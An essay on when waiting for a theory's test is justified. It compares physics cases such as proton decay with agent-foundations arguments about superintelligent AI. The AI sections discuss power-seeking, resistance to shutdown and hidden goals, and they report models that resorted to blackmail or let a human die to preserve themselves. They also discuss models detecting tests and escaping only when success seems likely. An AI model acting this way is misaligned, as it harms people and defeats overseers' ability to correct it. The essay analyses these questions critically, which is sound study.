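Physicists waited 99 years for gravitational waves and 48 for the Higgs boson, and they found both. That cannot be what justified the waiting, because nobody knew the outcome at the time. A useful criterion has to apply while the test is still pending. The cases so far suggest six candidates:

1. The theory grows out of a parent theory that has passed independent tests.
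2. The theory implies where its test must take place, for example below what energy.
3. Some named observation would count against the theory, and its supporters lose confidence when a search that should have found something does not.
4. Indirect or partial tests arrive during the wait.
5. Only the instrument is missing, and the theory is complete enough to yield a prediction.
6. People keep their belief in proportion to the evidence, however hard they work on the theory.

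None of these is necessary or sufficient for justified patience. Even a theory that meets nearly all of them can be false, as the search for proton decay showed.

### A theory that named its test and failed it

In 1974 Georgi and Glashow proposed that the strong, weak and electromagnetic forces are a single force that looks like three at low energies. Physicists call such a proposal a grand unified theory, and they call this one SU(5), after its symmetry group. The standard model has 12 force carriers and SU(5) has 24. The 12 new ones are very heavy X bosons that can turn quarks into leptons, the group of particles that includes the electron (Nagata, Hebecker and Hisano, *Grand Unified Theories*, 2025). A proton could therefore decay, which nobody has ever observed. Two of its three quarks could become a positron and an antiquark, and the antiquark would join the remaining quark to form a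 pion.

The theory also implied how often this should happen. The X boson's mass M had to be close to the energy at which the three forces become equally strong, and physicists could estimate that energy from the forces' measured strengths. The proton's lifetime is then roughly

τ ≈ M^4 / (α² × m_p^5)

where α is the strength of the unified force and m_p is the proton's mass. If α is 1/40 and M is 7 × 10^14 GeV, the lifetime comes to about 10^31 years. SU(5) is the smallest possible grand unified group, so it has the fewest superheavy particles, and *Baryon Number Violation* (2013) points out that this leaves the least room for uncertainty. *Search for Proton Decay via p→νK+ using 260 kiloton·year data of Super-Kamiokande* (2014) gives the prediction as 10^31 years, within a factor of ten either way. *With Neutrino Masses Revealed, Proton Decay is the Missing Link* sets a conservative ceiling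 of 10^32 years.

Nobody can watch one proton long enough to expect it to decay, but a kiloton of water contains about 3 × 10^32 protons. In the early 1980s physicists began watching the IMB detector, a large tank of water in a salt mine near Cleveland. *History of "Anomalous" Atmospheric Neutrino Events* (LoSecco, 2016), written by a physicist who worked on IMB, gives the detector's usable mass as a bit over 3.3 kilotons. If the proton's lifetime were 10^31 years, about 110 protons in that mass should have decayed every year, and if it were 10^32 years, about 11. IMB found no proton decay.

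The strongest limit comes from Super-Kamiokande, a larger tank in Japan. In *Search for proton decay via p→e+π0 and p→μ+π0*, Takenaka, Abe and colleagues (2020) analysed data from 1996 to 2018 and found no candidate for a decay into a positron and a neutral pion. They concluded with 90% confidence that the lifetime for this decay exceeds 2.4 × 10^34 years. This limit is 2,400 times the central prediction and 240 times the conservative ceiling.

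Physicists were right to build the detectors even though SU(5), the theory they built them to test, was false. The detectors also produced results that did not depend on SU(5). *DUSEL Theory White Paper* (2008) notes that IMB and Kamiokande, a detector in Japan, detected neutrinos from an exploding star in 1987. LoSecco describes how the IMB group found fewer atmospheric neutrinos of one kind than expected, a puzzle that led to the discovery that neutrinos have mass.

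Refuting the simplest form of SU(5) did not refute grand unification. Dardashti, Fischer and Harlander (2025) explain in *The life cycle of scientific principles* that the failure of one theory refutes a principle that allows no others, but hardly affects a principle that allows a great many. The simplest supersymmetric version of SU(5) failed too, as *Not Even Decoupling Can Save Minimal Supersymmetric SU(5)* argues, but more complicated versions predict proton lifetimes from 10^32 to 10^35 years.

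Takhistov (2026) adds in *Experimental Tests of Baryon and Lepton Number Conservation* that a null result need not mean that the X boson is very heavy, because some symmetry may forbid the simplest decays. This is a fair point, but a theorist who adds such a symmetry after every null result is doing what Popper objected to in Marx's followers. The general idea still faces a serious test. According to *Ad Astra White Paper* (2026), the Hyper-Kamiokande detector will start in 2028 and, together with two others, should be able to test proton lifetimes of up to about 10^35 years. By the late 2030s, physicists will either have seen a proton decay or have ruled out much of the remaining range.

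Even the original theory has defenders. Senjanović and Zantedeschi (2024) admit in *Minimal SU(5) theory on the edge* that they had pronounced it dead themselves. Its simplest form also gives some particles the wrong masses, and its three forces never become equally strong at one energy. They repair both faults with extra interactions, but the X boson then has a mass of at most 2 × 10^14 GeV, and by the formula above the proton should last less than 10^29 years. They therefore choose how quarks and leptons mix so that the proton lives about 100,000 times longer. The repair looks contrived, but it does add the prediction that if experimenters raised the limit on the proton's lifetime tenfold, there would have to be a new particle below 100 TeV.

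### Two waits that paid off

Each beta decay of a given kind releases the same energy, but the electrons come out with different energies. In 1930 Wolfgang Pauli proposed that an unseen neutral particle, the neutrino, carries off the rest of the energy. Four years later Hans Bethe and Rudolf Peierls estimated from Fermi's new theory that a neutrino could cross about a thousand light-years of solid matter, and they concluded that there was no practical way to observe one.

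Their estimate was reasonable, but they did not foresee nuclear reactors. In 1956 Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines placed a detector beside a reactor in South Carolina, where more than 10^13 antineutrinos passed through each square centimetre per second, and recorded about three an hour. The neutrino had already passed an indirect test in the 1930s. Niels Bohr had suggested that energy is conserved only on average in beta decay, which would mean that an electron should occasionally emerge with more energy than the decay released. Measurements instead showed a sharp upper limit on the electrons' energy.

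Atoms took longer to confirm. John Dalton used them in 1808 to explain why elements combine in fixed proportions, a century before Perrin's measurements. In 1860 James Clerk Maxwell deduced from the motion of molecules that the friction in a gas does not depend on its density. This surprised him so much that he did the experiment himself, which confirmed it. But his theory also implied that the heat needed to warm air at constant pressure should be 1.33 times the heat needed at constant volume, and the measured ratio was 1.41. Maxwell thought this mismatch might refute the theory. The full explanation came only with quantum mechanics, which implies that some of a molecule's possible motions take up almost no heat at room temperature.

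### Where each criterion breaks down

Dalton's atomic theory did not descend from any tested theory, so a theory can be right without a tested parent theory. SU(5) extended the methods of the tested electroweak theory, but it was false. A parent theory's record supports a new theory most when physicists could not drop the new theory without damaging the parent, as with the Higgs mechanism.

Pauli was right to propose the neutrino in 1930, even though he could not have said how often it would react with matter. A preacher who announces that the world will end next Tuesday has said exactly when his claim can be tested, but that gives nobody a reason to believe him. The no-lose theorem for gravity also specifies an energy, the Planck scale, but nobody knows how to reach it.

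The requirement that some observation count against the theory is the hardest to give up. But if physicists had applied it rigidly in 1860, they would have abandoned atoms because of the heat capacity of air. How far an adverse result should lower confidence depends partly on what else the theory has got right. If no result could ever lower confidence in a theory, though, being patient with it is no different from treating it as unfalsifiable. The preacher example again shows that meeting this requirement is not enough to justify patience.

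A prediction can also go without partial tests for a long time. Nobody had tested general relativity's account of gravitational radiation before observations of the binary pulsar, yet a physicist in 1960 could still reasonably take the prediction seriously. Nineteenth-century aether theories, by contrast, passed several striking partial tests and then failed the decisive one.

Atomism, which had to wait for Einstein's calculation, shows that an incomplete theory deserves some patience as long as people are making progress toward completing it. A complete theory may deserve less patience if its only distinctive prediction concerns the Planck scale.

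Proportioning belief to evidence is a virtue of people, so whether they do it reveals little about the theory. Someone who gives astrology one chance in a million may be following the evidence and still have no reason to wait for astrology to succeed. Weber trusted his detections long after other physicists had stopped, but gravitational waves remained just as testable.

The criteria work better together because they assess different things. A theory's connection to an already tested theory and its results in partial tests bear on whether it is likely to be true. Whether the wait can end depends on whether physicists have said where to look and what observation would count against the theory. Knowing what is missing for a test helps people decide whether to build a machine or do more theoretical work.

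### Scoring the cases

The table applies the criteria to the physics cases and adds minimal SU(5) for comparison. Entries for the settled cases describe the period before the decisive test.

| Theory | Tested parent | Place stated | Adverse result possible | Partial tests | Only instrument missing | Belief in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational waves | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 1979 | Partly | Yes |
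| Higgs boson | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supersymmetry near 1 TeV | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| WIMPs | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| String theory | Partly | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Anthropic prediction | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| Minimal SU(5) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |

Gravitational waves get "partly" for the instrument because experts disagreed into the 1980s about whether orbiting stars emit them. Minimal SU(5) gets "partly" for partial tests because the three forces seemed at first to reach equal strength at one energy, but better measurements showed they do not.

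Supersymmetry is an extension that the standard model does not need, and naturalness only suggests a mass range for the superpartners, so null results cannot rule out heavy ones. The best partial test of supersymmetry compares the strengths of the forces. Nagata and colleagues show that if the superpartners exist, two of the measured strengths imply a value of 0.117 for the third, and experimenters measure 0.1180 ± 0.0009. This agreement is partly luck, because a fuller calculation with most partners at 1 TeV gives about 0.126, and theorists then have to adjust the theory at very high energies to close the gap. The entry for the instrument is "no" because the theory does not predict the partners' masses. Many physicists expected more from the LHC than naturalness could justify.

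Astronomers have good evidence of dark matter, but it does not favour WIMPs over other candidates, so WIMPs get "partly" for the parent and "no" for partial tests. The place gets "partly" because the standard calculation leaves open how often a WIMP strikes a nucleus. The "yes" for the instrument will hold only until neutrinos swamp the detectors. The "yes" for belief is a judgement about the field, much of which turned to other candidates as the limits tightened.

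String theorists would dispute some of the entries for string theory. They could cite the entropy of black holes as a partial test, but nobody has measured that entropy. They could also cite the dark-energy conjecture as refutable, but they could give it up and keep the theory. The entry for the parent theory is "partly" because string theory extends its parent's methods far beyond tested energies. The entry for belief is "partly" because Polchinski's estimate of a 98.5% probability that string theory is correct was far too high, while many others now defend only working on the theory.

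Weinberg said in advance what would count as failure, but physicists can change the prior or the measure after an adverse result, so the anthropic prediction gets "partly" on whether such a result would count against it. The measured value of the cosmological constant tested the prediction, but weakly, and no instrument could observe the other universes. Data give some support to inflation, which supplies part of the argument's background, but none to the landscape. The prediction gets "yes" on whether belief is proportionate to the evidence, because Martel and colleagues drew only a modest conclusion from a single value.

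### What Popper, Lakatos, Laudan and Dawid would require

All four philosophers could have approved of building IMB. They would disagree about nearly everything lower in the table.

Popper would insist that a theory's supporters name in advance an observation that would count against it. He would give the parent theory's record no weight, because he rejected the idea that past success makes a theory probable. By his standard, minimal SU(5) was an excellent theory. In his view, a physicist who predicted higher superpartner masses each time a search found nothing would be weakening supersymmetry, even if she lowered her confidence every time as Bayes' formula requires.

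Lakatos would judge the whole series of repairs to a theory and give the most weight to partial tests. He would have excused Maxwell's wrong prediction for the heat capacity of air because the same programme had led to the surprising result about friction in gases. He would accept that string theory is incomplete, but after fifty years he would ask which new fact about the world it had led anyone to discover. If the answer were "none yet", he would still not think anyone was obliged to abandon it.

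Laudan thought scientists may pursue the theory that is solving problems fastest but should accept only the one that has solved the most. He counted conceptual problems too, so he could approve of work on string theory while refusing to accept the theory. In 1983 he argued that philosophers should stop trying to separate science from non-science and instead ask how well the evidence supports each claim, so he would have little use for the label "unfalsifiable".

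Dawid would give the most weight to the parent's record and to the failure to find rivals. That failure is not on the list because it does not tell anyone what to look for or when to give up. Dawid is content with predictions from the finished theory, so string theory's "no" entries in the middle of the table trouble him less than they would trouble Popper.

Oriti would add that individual scientists may hold on to a theory through a long wait only if others in the field are developing alternatives, because tenacity without rivals turns into dogma. He also argues that a rival can suggest a test that nobody would otherwise have thought of. In the search for proton decay, a rival theory widened the test. Flipped SU(5) predicts that a larger share of decays should produce an antimuon instead of a positron, so Takenaka and colleagues searched for both. They found one candidate with an antimuon,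 about as many as they expected ordinary neutrinos to produce.

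## Do theories of superintelligent agents meet the same criteria?

Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual research on idealised goal-directed agents, aimed at understanding AI systems far more capable than today's. Much of it began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. Two of its ideas, coherence theorems and instrumental convergence, play a large part in arguments that superintelligence would be dangerous. Nobody can test either on a superintelligence, so defenders of the field ask for patience, much as string theorists do.

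### Coherence theorems

Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a cent for each swap to a fruit it prefers. If it starts with an apple, a trader can trade it a cherry for the apple, then a banana for the cherry, then the apple for the banana. The agent then has its apple back but is three cents poorer, and the trader can repeat this until the agent's money runs out.

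Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, sets out an argument based on such cases. Unless an agent maximises expected utility, someone can offer it a series of trades that leads to a guaranteed loss. Very capable systems are unlikely to let that happen, so they are likely to maximise expected utility. This means that they act as if they had given each outcome o a number U(o) and always chose the action a with the largest value of

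EU(a) = the sum, over all outcomes o, of P(o given a) × U(o)

In the best-known theorem in this area, from the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences meet a few conditions acts as if it is maximizing expected utility. One condition is that the preferences never run in a circle. Another is completeness, which means that, given any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. The theorem assumes these conditions and does not prove that an agent that breaks them will lose anything. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who posts as EJT, argued in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that researchers had for about fifteen years cited theorems that do not exist.

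Completeness is the weak point. Someone may have no preference between a holiday in Rome and one in Oslo, and still have none if Oslo comes with $10. If she starts with Oslo and the $10, a trader could get her to swap them for Rome, and then swap Rome for Oslo without the $10. But she can avoid this loss by never accepting anything worse than an option she has already given up, even though no single utility function describes her preferences. *Let's look for coherence theorems* gives a more precise version of the disputed claim, that any strategy that does not maximise utility could be made strictly better, and proves that it is false in general.

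Another objection is that any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. Take everything that an agent does in its lifetime, and define

U(h) = 1 if h is exactly that history, and U(h) = 0 otherwise

Whatever an agent does, its behaviour maximises some utility function. A stone lying in a field maximises one that ranks lying there highest, and a fruit buyer that pays a cent for every swap maximises one that ranks making those payments highest. The bare claim that a superintelligence will maximise expected utility is therefore compatible with anything it does, just as a theory that makes no predictions in a regime is trivially viable there.

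Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends the argument against Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had criticised it. The claim in her title, that there is a pressure towards pursuing goals, is weaker than the one the theorem's supporters made. It is plausible, because an agent that notices it is losing money by trading in circles has a reason to change its preferences. But this pressure leads to a prediction only if we know what the agent cares about, and the theorems do not tell us what an AI system will care about. If an agent cares only about fruit and money, for example, then paying three cents to end up with the same apple refutes the claim that it maximises expected utility.

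### Instrumental convergence

Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued around 2010 that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate ones. An agent that wants to cure cancer and one that wants to make paper clips would both benefit from money and computers, and neither could finish its work if someone switched it off.

Alexander Turner and colleagues turned part of this into a theorem, which *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains with a small example. An agent can enter a left room, enter a right room or shut down. Its possible futures in the right room include a copy of those in the left room, which include a copy of shutdown. The theorem implies that "most" reward functions rank going right above going left, and both above shutting down. This holds however much the agent discounts later rewards.

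Counting the final states shows why. Suppose shutdown leads to one final state, the left room to two others and the right room to three more. If rewards are assigned to the six states at random, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. Shutting down is then the agent's best choice in one case in six, going left in one in three and going right in one in two.

The theorem is sound, but "most" means most of the possible ways of distributing rewards among the states, and developers do not pick goals at random. Weinberg's argument about the cosmological constant had a similar weakness, since it needed an assumption about how common each value is. The theorem also does not show that catastrophe would follow. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents who care about the distant future will accumulate resources at others' expense, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*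 objects that they offer no extended argument for this.

According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow found that an agent with randomly chosen desires is biased towards keeping those desires and towards choices that leave it more options later. He found no such bias towards survival, and would not give "better than even odds" to such an agent choosing what keeps it alive. *The Veto Variable* replies that no general bias is needed, because an agent with any goal that takes a month of work is less likely to achieve it if shut down after a week. But this argument depends on the agent having such a goal and caring about nothing that outweighs it.

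Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that the thesis contains "at least an element of truth" but may predict little. Without knowing an agent's final goals, we often cannot say which option gives it more power. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) adds that self-preservation can be useful for many goals, but that this does not imply that agents will resist shutdown on a catastrophic scale. The catastrophic conclusion needs strong further premises, which nobody has yet stated precisely and supported.

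### The deferred-test defence

Language models have given researchers something to compare these ideas with, and millions of people use such models every day without coming to harm. Defenders of the theories reply that this is the wrong comparison. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The theories concern agents that model the world, make plans and pursue goals with greater ability than any human.
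2. Present models are not agents of this kind.
3. The behaviour of present models is therefore poor evidence about such agents.
4. So nothing that present models do can refute the theories.

*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (Ruthenis, 2023) is an early statement of this view. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system about as generally capable as a human.) Ruthenis accepts the evidence that language models do not secretly plot, and takes it to show that they will never become AGI. He compares studying them to studying gorillas' brains in order to win philosophical debates against humans. He argues that anyone who claims language models and AGI overlap bears the burden of proof.

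Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend the third premise differently in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect trouble from AIs trained by methods like today's, so they cannot dismiss present models as a different kind of system. Their online supplement calls these models "noisy sources of evidence" because developers repeatedly trained them to sound friendly. This is an argument from underdetermination, since many different goals could lead a model to act nicely now but would lead to very different behaviour once it had more power.

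In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) gives the defence as a working researcher. He cannot experiment on powerful agents "because they don't exist", and he thinks existing models do not display what he is trying to understand. He believes the answers already follow from what people know about agents, just as the truth of a conjecture follows from the axioms.

Physicists were right to disregard the null results of the early gravitational-wave detectors, because the quadrupole formula had already implied them. Supporters of agent foundations have no such formula. No calculation published before present models existed gives the strength a model would need to show the effect, though supporters can still say that present models are too weak.

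The fourth step also claims more than the third supports, because weak evidence can accumulate. Suppose each of fifty independent observations of a well-behaved model is only 5% less likely if the theory is true than if it is false. Together they would lower confidence in the theory from 50% to about 7%. The defence can answer that these observations are not independent, since models trained in similar ways to please users will behave similarly. That is a good objection to counting conversations, but a weaker one to running varied experiments. A commenter on Ruthenis's essay made this point, arguing that researchers could learn a good deal by deliberately building models with a dangerous trait and studying them. Ruthenis conceded that his title might have overstated the case, but he stood by most of the argument.

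His version could at least be refuted. He wrote that developers could make language models a thousand times larger and "they're not gonna grow agency", and that such models would never invent whole new fields of science on their own. He thought that whatever keeps them safe also limits their ability, so a language model that did original research without any hidden plotting would contradict him. The same commenter put the chance of something close to this at about 15%, with AI able to automate research while doing all its complicated planning in readable text. The prediction about agency already looks doubtful, since developers now run language models as agents that use tools for long stretches.

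### The comparison with string theory

Nate Showell, commenting on Altair's post in August 2025, compared agent foundations with string theory as Sabine Hossenfelder describes it. He wrote that both fields have chosen subjects that shield them from experiments, with string theorists studying the Planck scale and agent foundations researchers studying idealised superintelligence. In his account, string theorists use known particles mainly as something to fit their models to, and agent foundations researchers use humans and existing AI systems the same way.

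Altair replied that Showell had misunderstood the field, or at least Altair's own part of it. Altair wanted a theory of "what the heck is up with agency at all??" that would make testable predictions about current and near-future systems. Showell answered that he had been describing the method rather than the goal, and asked to see the predictions. Altair denied that he or most of the field's best-known researchers work by reasoning about idealised superintelligences. Another reader offered an example of a prediction. Cole Wyeth had predicted that language models, without extra training, would be fairly good at predicting sequences drawn from the universal distribution, a mathematical ideal of prediction that favours sequences which short computer programs can produce. He reported that they apparently are good at this, but called the link to theory "very loose".

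Altair told another critic that he would look for ways to apply a theory once it made strong claims, but "I don't even have one yet, so there's not really anything to check." He had been working toward one for over three years and thought it might take a few more.

The comparison with string theory is partly right, because both theories are unfinished and finishing them might allow an immediate test against known facts. But testing is easier in agent foundations, since humans, animals, companies and language models are all agents to some degree, and anyone can study them. If Altair's theory covers agency in general, it applies to these existing systems, and he cannot use the deferred-test defence when its predictions about them fail. A researcher who says that the theory applies only to superintelligence can still use that defence, but can no longer test the theory on existing systems.

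In his post, Altair treats existing models as irrelevant to his research, but in his comments he promises predictions about them. These positions are in some tension, though he can reconcile them by saying that models are no help in finding the theory but will be useful for checking it.

### The charge of unfalsifiability

The most direct attack on the 2025 book is *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), by the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that works on automating jobs. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand evidence from an actual superintelligence, but they ask for a theory that has passed some test before then. They call a theory of how AI training works "functionally unfalsifiable" if it predicts nothing about any system before superintelligence. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models or how easily developers would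 make them behave well, yet have always found the new evidence compatible with their views.

They also compare the claim that a friendly AI may be hiding its real goals to the suspicion that a colleague who brings cookies to the office has poisoned them. Someone could raise the same suspicion about any act of kindness. The comparison is a little unfair, because we know a great deal about what motivates people who bake for their colleagues, and much less about what, if anything, motivates a language model. But it does identify the problem that a theory compatible with both good and bad behaviour is not supported by either.

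In the title of his Lawfare review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) makes a milder complaint about the book, since people may eventually settle those questions.

Defenders have replied in several ways. One reader, commenting on a copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that, as a matter of logic, a future system can pose a risk whatever present systems do. The relevant behaviour, the reader wrote, might not appear "until you have very capable systems". Sound logic deserves weight without data, but only as much as its premises do, and the premises here include empirical claims about what training does to a neural network.

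S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, gives a more useful answer by naming what would have to be true for the book to be wrong. Beings far more powerful than humans would have to be impossible, or testing weaker systems would have to make it easy to align such beings (make their goals agree with what people want), or alignment would have to carry over easily from weaker systems to stronger ones. The last condition suggests experiments, because researchers can check whether good behaviour survives when a small model is made somewhat larger. The argument would be easier to test if its supporters said in advance how many such successes would change their minds.

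Falsifiability also depends on which rival a theory is compared with. The prediction that AI systems would become general and act on their own could have failed. Its success counts against the view that AI would remain a set of narrow tools, but not against the view that AI agents will be capable and friendly. Testing the book's theory against that second view requires an observation that the two predict differently.

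### Applying the criteria

Agent foundations has a parent theory, expected utility, which is central to economics, game theory and the mathematics of machine learning. But expected utility describes real agents poorly. In a dollar version of a problem Maurice Allais posed in 1953, people choose between a certain $1 million and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain million but also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million, and no utility function is consistent with both choices. Humans are the most capable general agents anyone has studied, and they break the rule that superintelligences are predicted to follow. Machine learning would also work just as well if trained systems turned out not to maximise utility, so the parent theory's success gives little support to agent foundations.

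Nobody has stated a capability level at which the effects must appear. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish a "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone, from an "after", when it could. This defines the level by its consequences, which nobody can determine in advance by examining a model. Tarsney comes closest to specifying a level, because he finds that convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. His result implies a direction in which to look for the effects, as naturalness did for superpartners, but it sets no upper limit on the level. Whenever a more capable model behaves well, a supporter can therefore say that the level must be higher.

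Partial tests in present systems do exist, but the two sides read the same results in opposite ways:

| Observation | Defenders' reading | Barnett and colleagues' reading |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots are friendly in everyday use | Developers trained them to sound friendly | Developers can make AI safer by finding and fixing problems |
| Claude Opus 4, a model from the company Anthropic, resorted to blackmail | AI systems have alien drives | Blackmail is a human behaviour |
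| The chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" | A badly written instruction was enough to cause it, which is not true of people | Hitler was a human being |
| Models almost never plot to kill everyone | No present model could succeed, so none would try | The theory most naturally predicts such plots |

Neither side defined "alien" or "human" before seeing these results, so their disagreement about the results cannot be settled. S.K. offers GPT-4o's fascination with spirals as a better example of an alien drive, because people have no obvious equivalent.

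Bayes' formula still constrains both sides, because bad behaviour in present models can support the theory only if its absence would have counted against it. Suppose someone gives the theory a 50% chance, and thinks that tests of present models have a 60% chance of finding blackmail or similar behaviour if the theory is true and a 30% chance if it is false. Finding such behaviour should raise her confidence in the theory to about 67%, and not finding it should lower her confidence to about 36%. Yudkowsky and Soares present the bad behaviour as just what their theory predicts, so they cannot also hold that good behaviour in comparable tests would have been no evidence against it. Ruthenis is more consistent, since he treated all behaviour of language models as nearly irrelevant, but the blackmail therefore gives his view no support.

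The complaint that the theory never predicts anything in advance is overstated. Omohundro wrote about self-protecting AI in 2008, and the book's list includes an Anthropic experiment in which several models, in a hypothetical scenario, chose to let a human die to preserve themselves. But language models learn from human writing, which is full of characters who want to live, so imitation could produce the same result. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* concludes that the case needs substantially more evidence of this kind. Experimenters could try to separate the two explanations by giving a model a task and threatening to switch it off either halfway through or after it has finished. Instrumental convergence implies that a model that cares only about the task should resist only in the first case, whereas a model imitating human fear should resist in both.

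Altair admits he has no theory yet, so his work does not meet the criterion of completeness. The coherence and convergence arguments are more developed, but neither yields a prediction about a particular system until someone adds an account of which goals training produces.

People vary a great deal in how well they proportion their belief to the evidence. Altair can justify years of work on the theory as pursuit, which requires only that the theory be promising. The book claims that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours, however it was trained. That claim requires acceptance, and nothing in the evidence so far supports that much confidence. S.K. argues that the case for caution does not need that confidence, because even a 20% chance of genocide would be a good reason not to build a superintelligence. This argument depends on how bad the outcome would be, which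 had no equivalent in physics.

### Rivals and track records

Dawid's no-alternatives argument hardly applies here, because agent foundations is a small field where rivals to the utility maximiser are already known. One is EJT's agent with incomplete preferences. Ruthenis mentions another, in which a trained AI is a collection of learned reactions to particular situations, with no single goal behind them. A coherence theorem could have given stronger support than a failed search for rivals, as the bootstrap result did for strings, by proving that none exist under stated conditions. But the theorem requires complete preferences, and critics have good reason to reject that condition.

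The meta-inductive argument has a different problem. Altair prefers the comparison with computer science, because Alan Turing worked out what computers can do before anyone had built a general-purpose one. He also points to cosmologists, who cannot experiment on the universe, and to the physicists whose first nuclear reactors and bombs mostly worked. Readers of his post added Einstein's thought experiments, Claude Shannon's theory of information and Erwin Schrödinger's prediction that genetic material would be an irregular crystal.

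These successes are impressive, but they resemble agent foundations only to a limited extent. Cosmologists had many observations, and nuclear physicists had measured how neutrons split uranium before they built anything large. Two readers also pointed out that Turing wrote his 1936 paper to solve a problem in pure mathematics, not to help people build better computers, as Altair thought. An anonymous commenter objected that people remember the mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the rest, and that computation may be unusual in having such a neat theory. Mateusz Bagiński, another reader, was sympathetic to Altair but thought agents might belong with complex systems such as living organisms, where researchers can prove some things but must observe or simulate the rest.

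The reference class problem arises here too, because patience with pure theory looks sensible if agent foundations is compared to Turing's work but mistaken if it is compared to biology or economics. Agent foundations researchers cannot appeal to their field's record, as particle physicists can, because none of its earlier theories were widely trusted before a test and then passed it.

### What a no-lose theorem would have to state

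A theorem like the one for the Higgs boson would help the field more than any comparison. It would prove that some new effect, whichever it is, must appear in AI systems below a stated level of capability. To do this it would have to supply:

- a measure of capability that researchers can apply to a system before it becomes dangerous;
- premises about such systems that experiments have already supported at lower levels;
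- a quantity that grows with capability and cannot grow beyond some limit unless something changes;
- a list of the possible changes, each of which researchers would recognise if it happened.

Turner's counting argument suggests how this might look. Let N be the number of final states that an agent can reach by staying on, and let shutdown lead to a single state. If rewards are assigned to the states at random, the share of agents that do best by shutting down is

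1 / (N + 1)

The share is 10% when N is 9 and 1% when N is 99. More capable agents can reach more states, so N could serve as the measure of capability. Suppose researchers trained many small agents with N at 99, gave each the chance to avoid shutdown, and found that half accepted it. Then either training does not distribute goals at random, or the agents do not reliably maximise their rewards. Either finding would be useful, and researchers could make it in a harmless simulated environment.

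The argument's weakness is in its premises. The Higgs theorem rested on a contradiction with quantum mechanics, whereas an AI that accepts shutdown contradicts nothing. The assumption of random goals is the most likely to fail, because developers choose rewards and training data deliberately, often to produce an agent that accepts shutdown. The argument is therefore closer to naturalness than to unitarity, since it describes what would be surprising if nobody had arranged it. To strengthen it, researchers would need a tested law that predicts which goals a given kind of training produces and how those goals change as systems become more capable.

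## What if the decisive test could be a catastrophe?

When the IMB detector saw no protons decay, physicists published the result and theorists revised their theories. A failed search for the Higgs boson would have led to the same kind of work. A test of the worst predictions about superintelligence might not allow such work. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the first superintelligence will kill everyone, so people could publish the result of the test only if the prediction were wrong.

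Their claim is still falsifiable in Popper's sense, because a friendly superintelligence would refute it. But the deferred-test defence relies on waiting for a test, and here running the test could cause the catastrophe.

### The first critical try

Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that people will have to solve the problem on what he calls the "first critical try". The reasoning has four steps:

1. Above some level of capability, an AI system with the wrong goals could kill everyone.
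2. Developers can safely test their methods only on systems below that level.
3. The first system above it will therefore put those methods into conditions that nobody has tried.
4. If the methods fail there, nobody gets to correct them.

Yudkowsky does not claim that the problem is impossible, and he compares it with the history of neural networks. For decades, most networks used a function called the sigmoid, which passes learning signals poorly from one layer to the next. Its slope never exceeds 1/4, so ten layers can weaken a signal by a factor of about a million. Researchers eventually found that a much simpler function, max(x, 0), works far better. He expects a textbook from the future to contain equally simple methods for AI safety, but he thinks people will face the critical try with the equivalent of sigmoids.

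Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replies in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that Yudkowsky often confuses two claims. Christiano agrees that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but not that they can learn nothing from experiments and failures before it. Researchers can already build small models that fail in the ways they fear, and can study in advance how a model might behave well only to deceive its developers. He also expects developers to keep training their systems as capability grows, so he doesn't think alignment methods need to survive one drastic jump.

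The dispute depends on whether a system that could not win a conflict with people shows how one that could win would behave. S.K. points out that current models can probably detect when people are testing them, and that a model may not attempt an escape unless it predicts that it would succeed. Supporters of Yudkowsky's argument compare such tests to giving a future dictator mock powers over one town, where the townspeople can still throw him out. The comparison fits a system that already has hidden plans, but it is less relevant to one whose training has not yet produced any. Researchers can study how such plans arise while the systems are weak.

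People also disagree about how much time there will be for such study. In the comments on *The Problem*, which makes the case for alarm, one reader estimated that three years of working with nearly human-level systems would make an AI takeover about three times less likely. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes a route in which developers first make a trustworthy replacement for human researchers, which then solves the remaining problems. That would help a great deal, but it moves the critical try earlier, to the point when people hand over the research to a system they may have misjudged. The Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists what happens before the first superhuman AI among the questions the book does not settle.

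Christiano is optimistic only about the science. Developers can sell useful AI products without solving alignment, so ordinary commercial failures will not force them to solve it in time. He thinks this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions.

### Igniting the atmosphere

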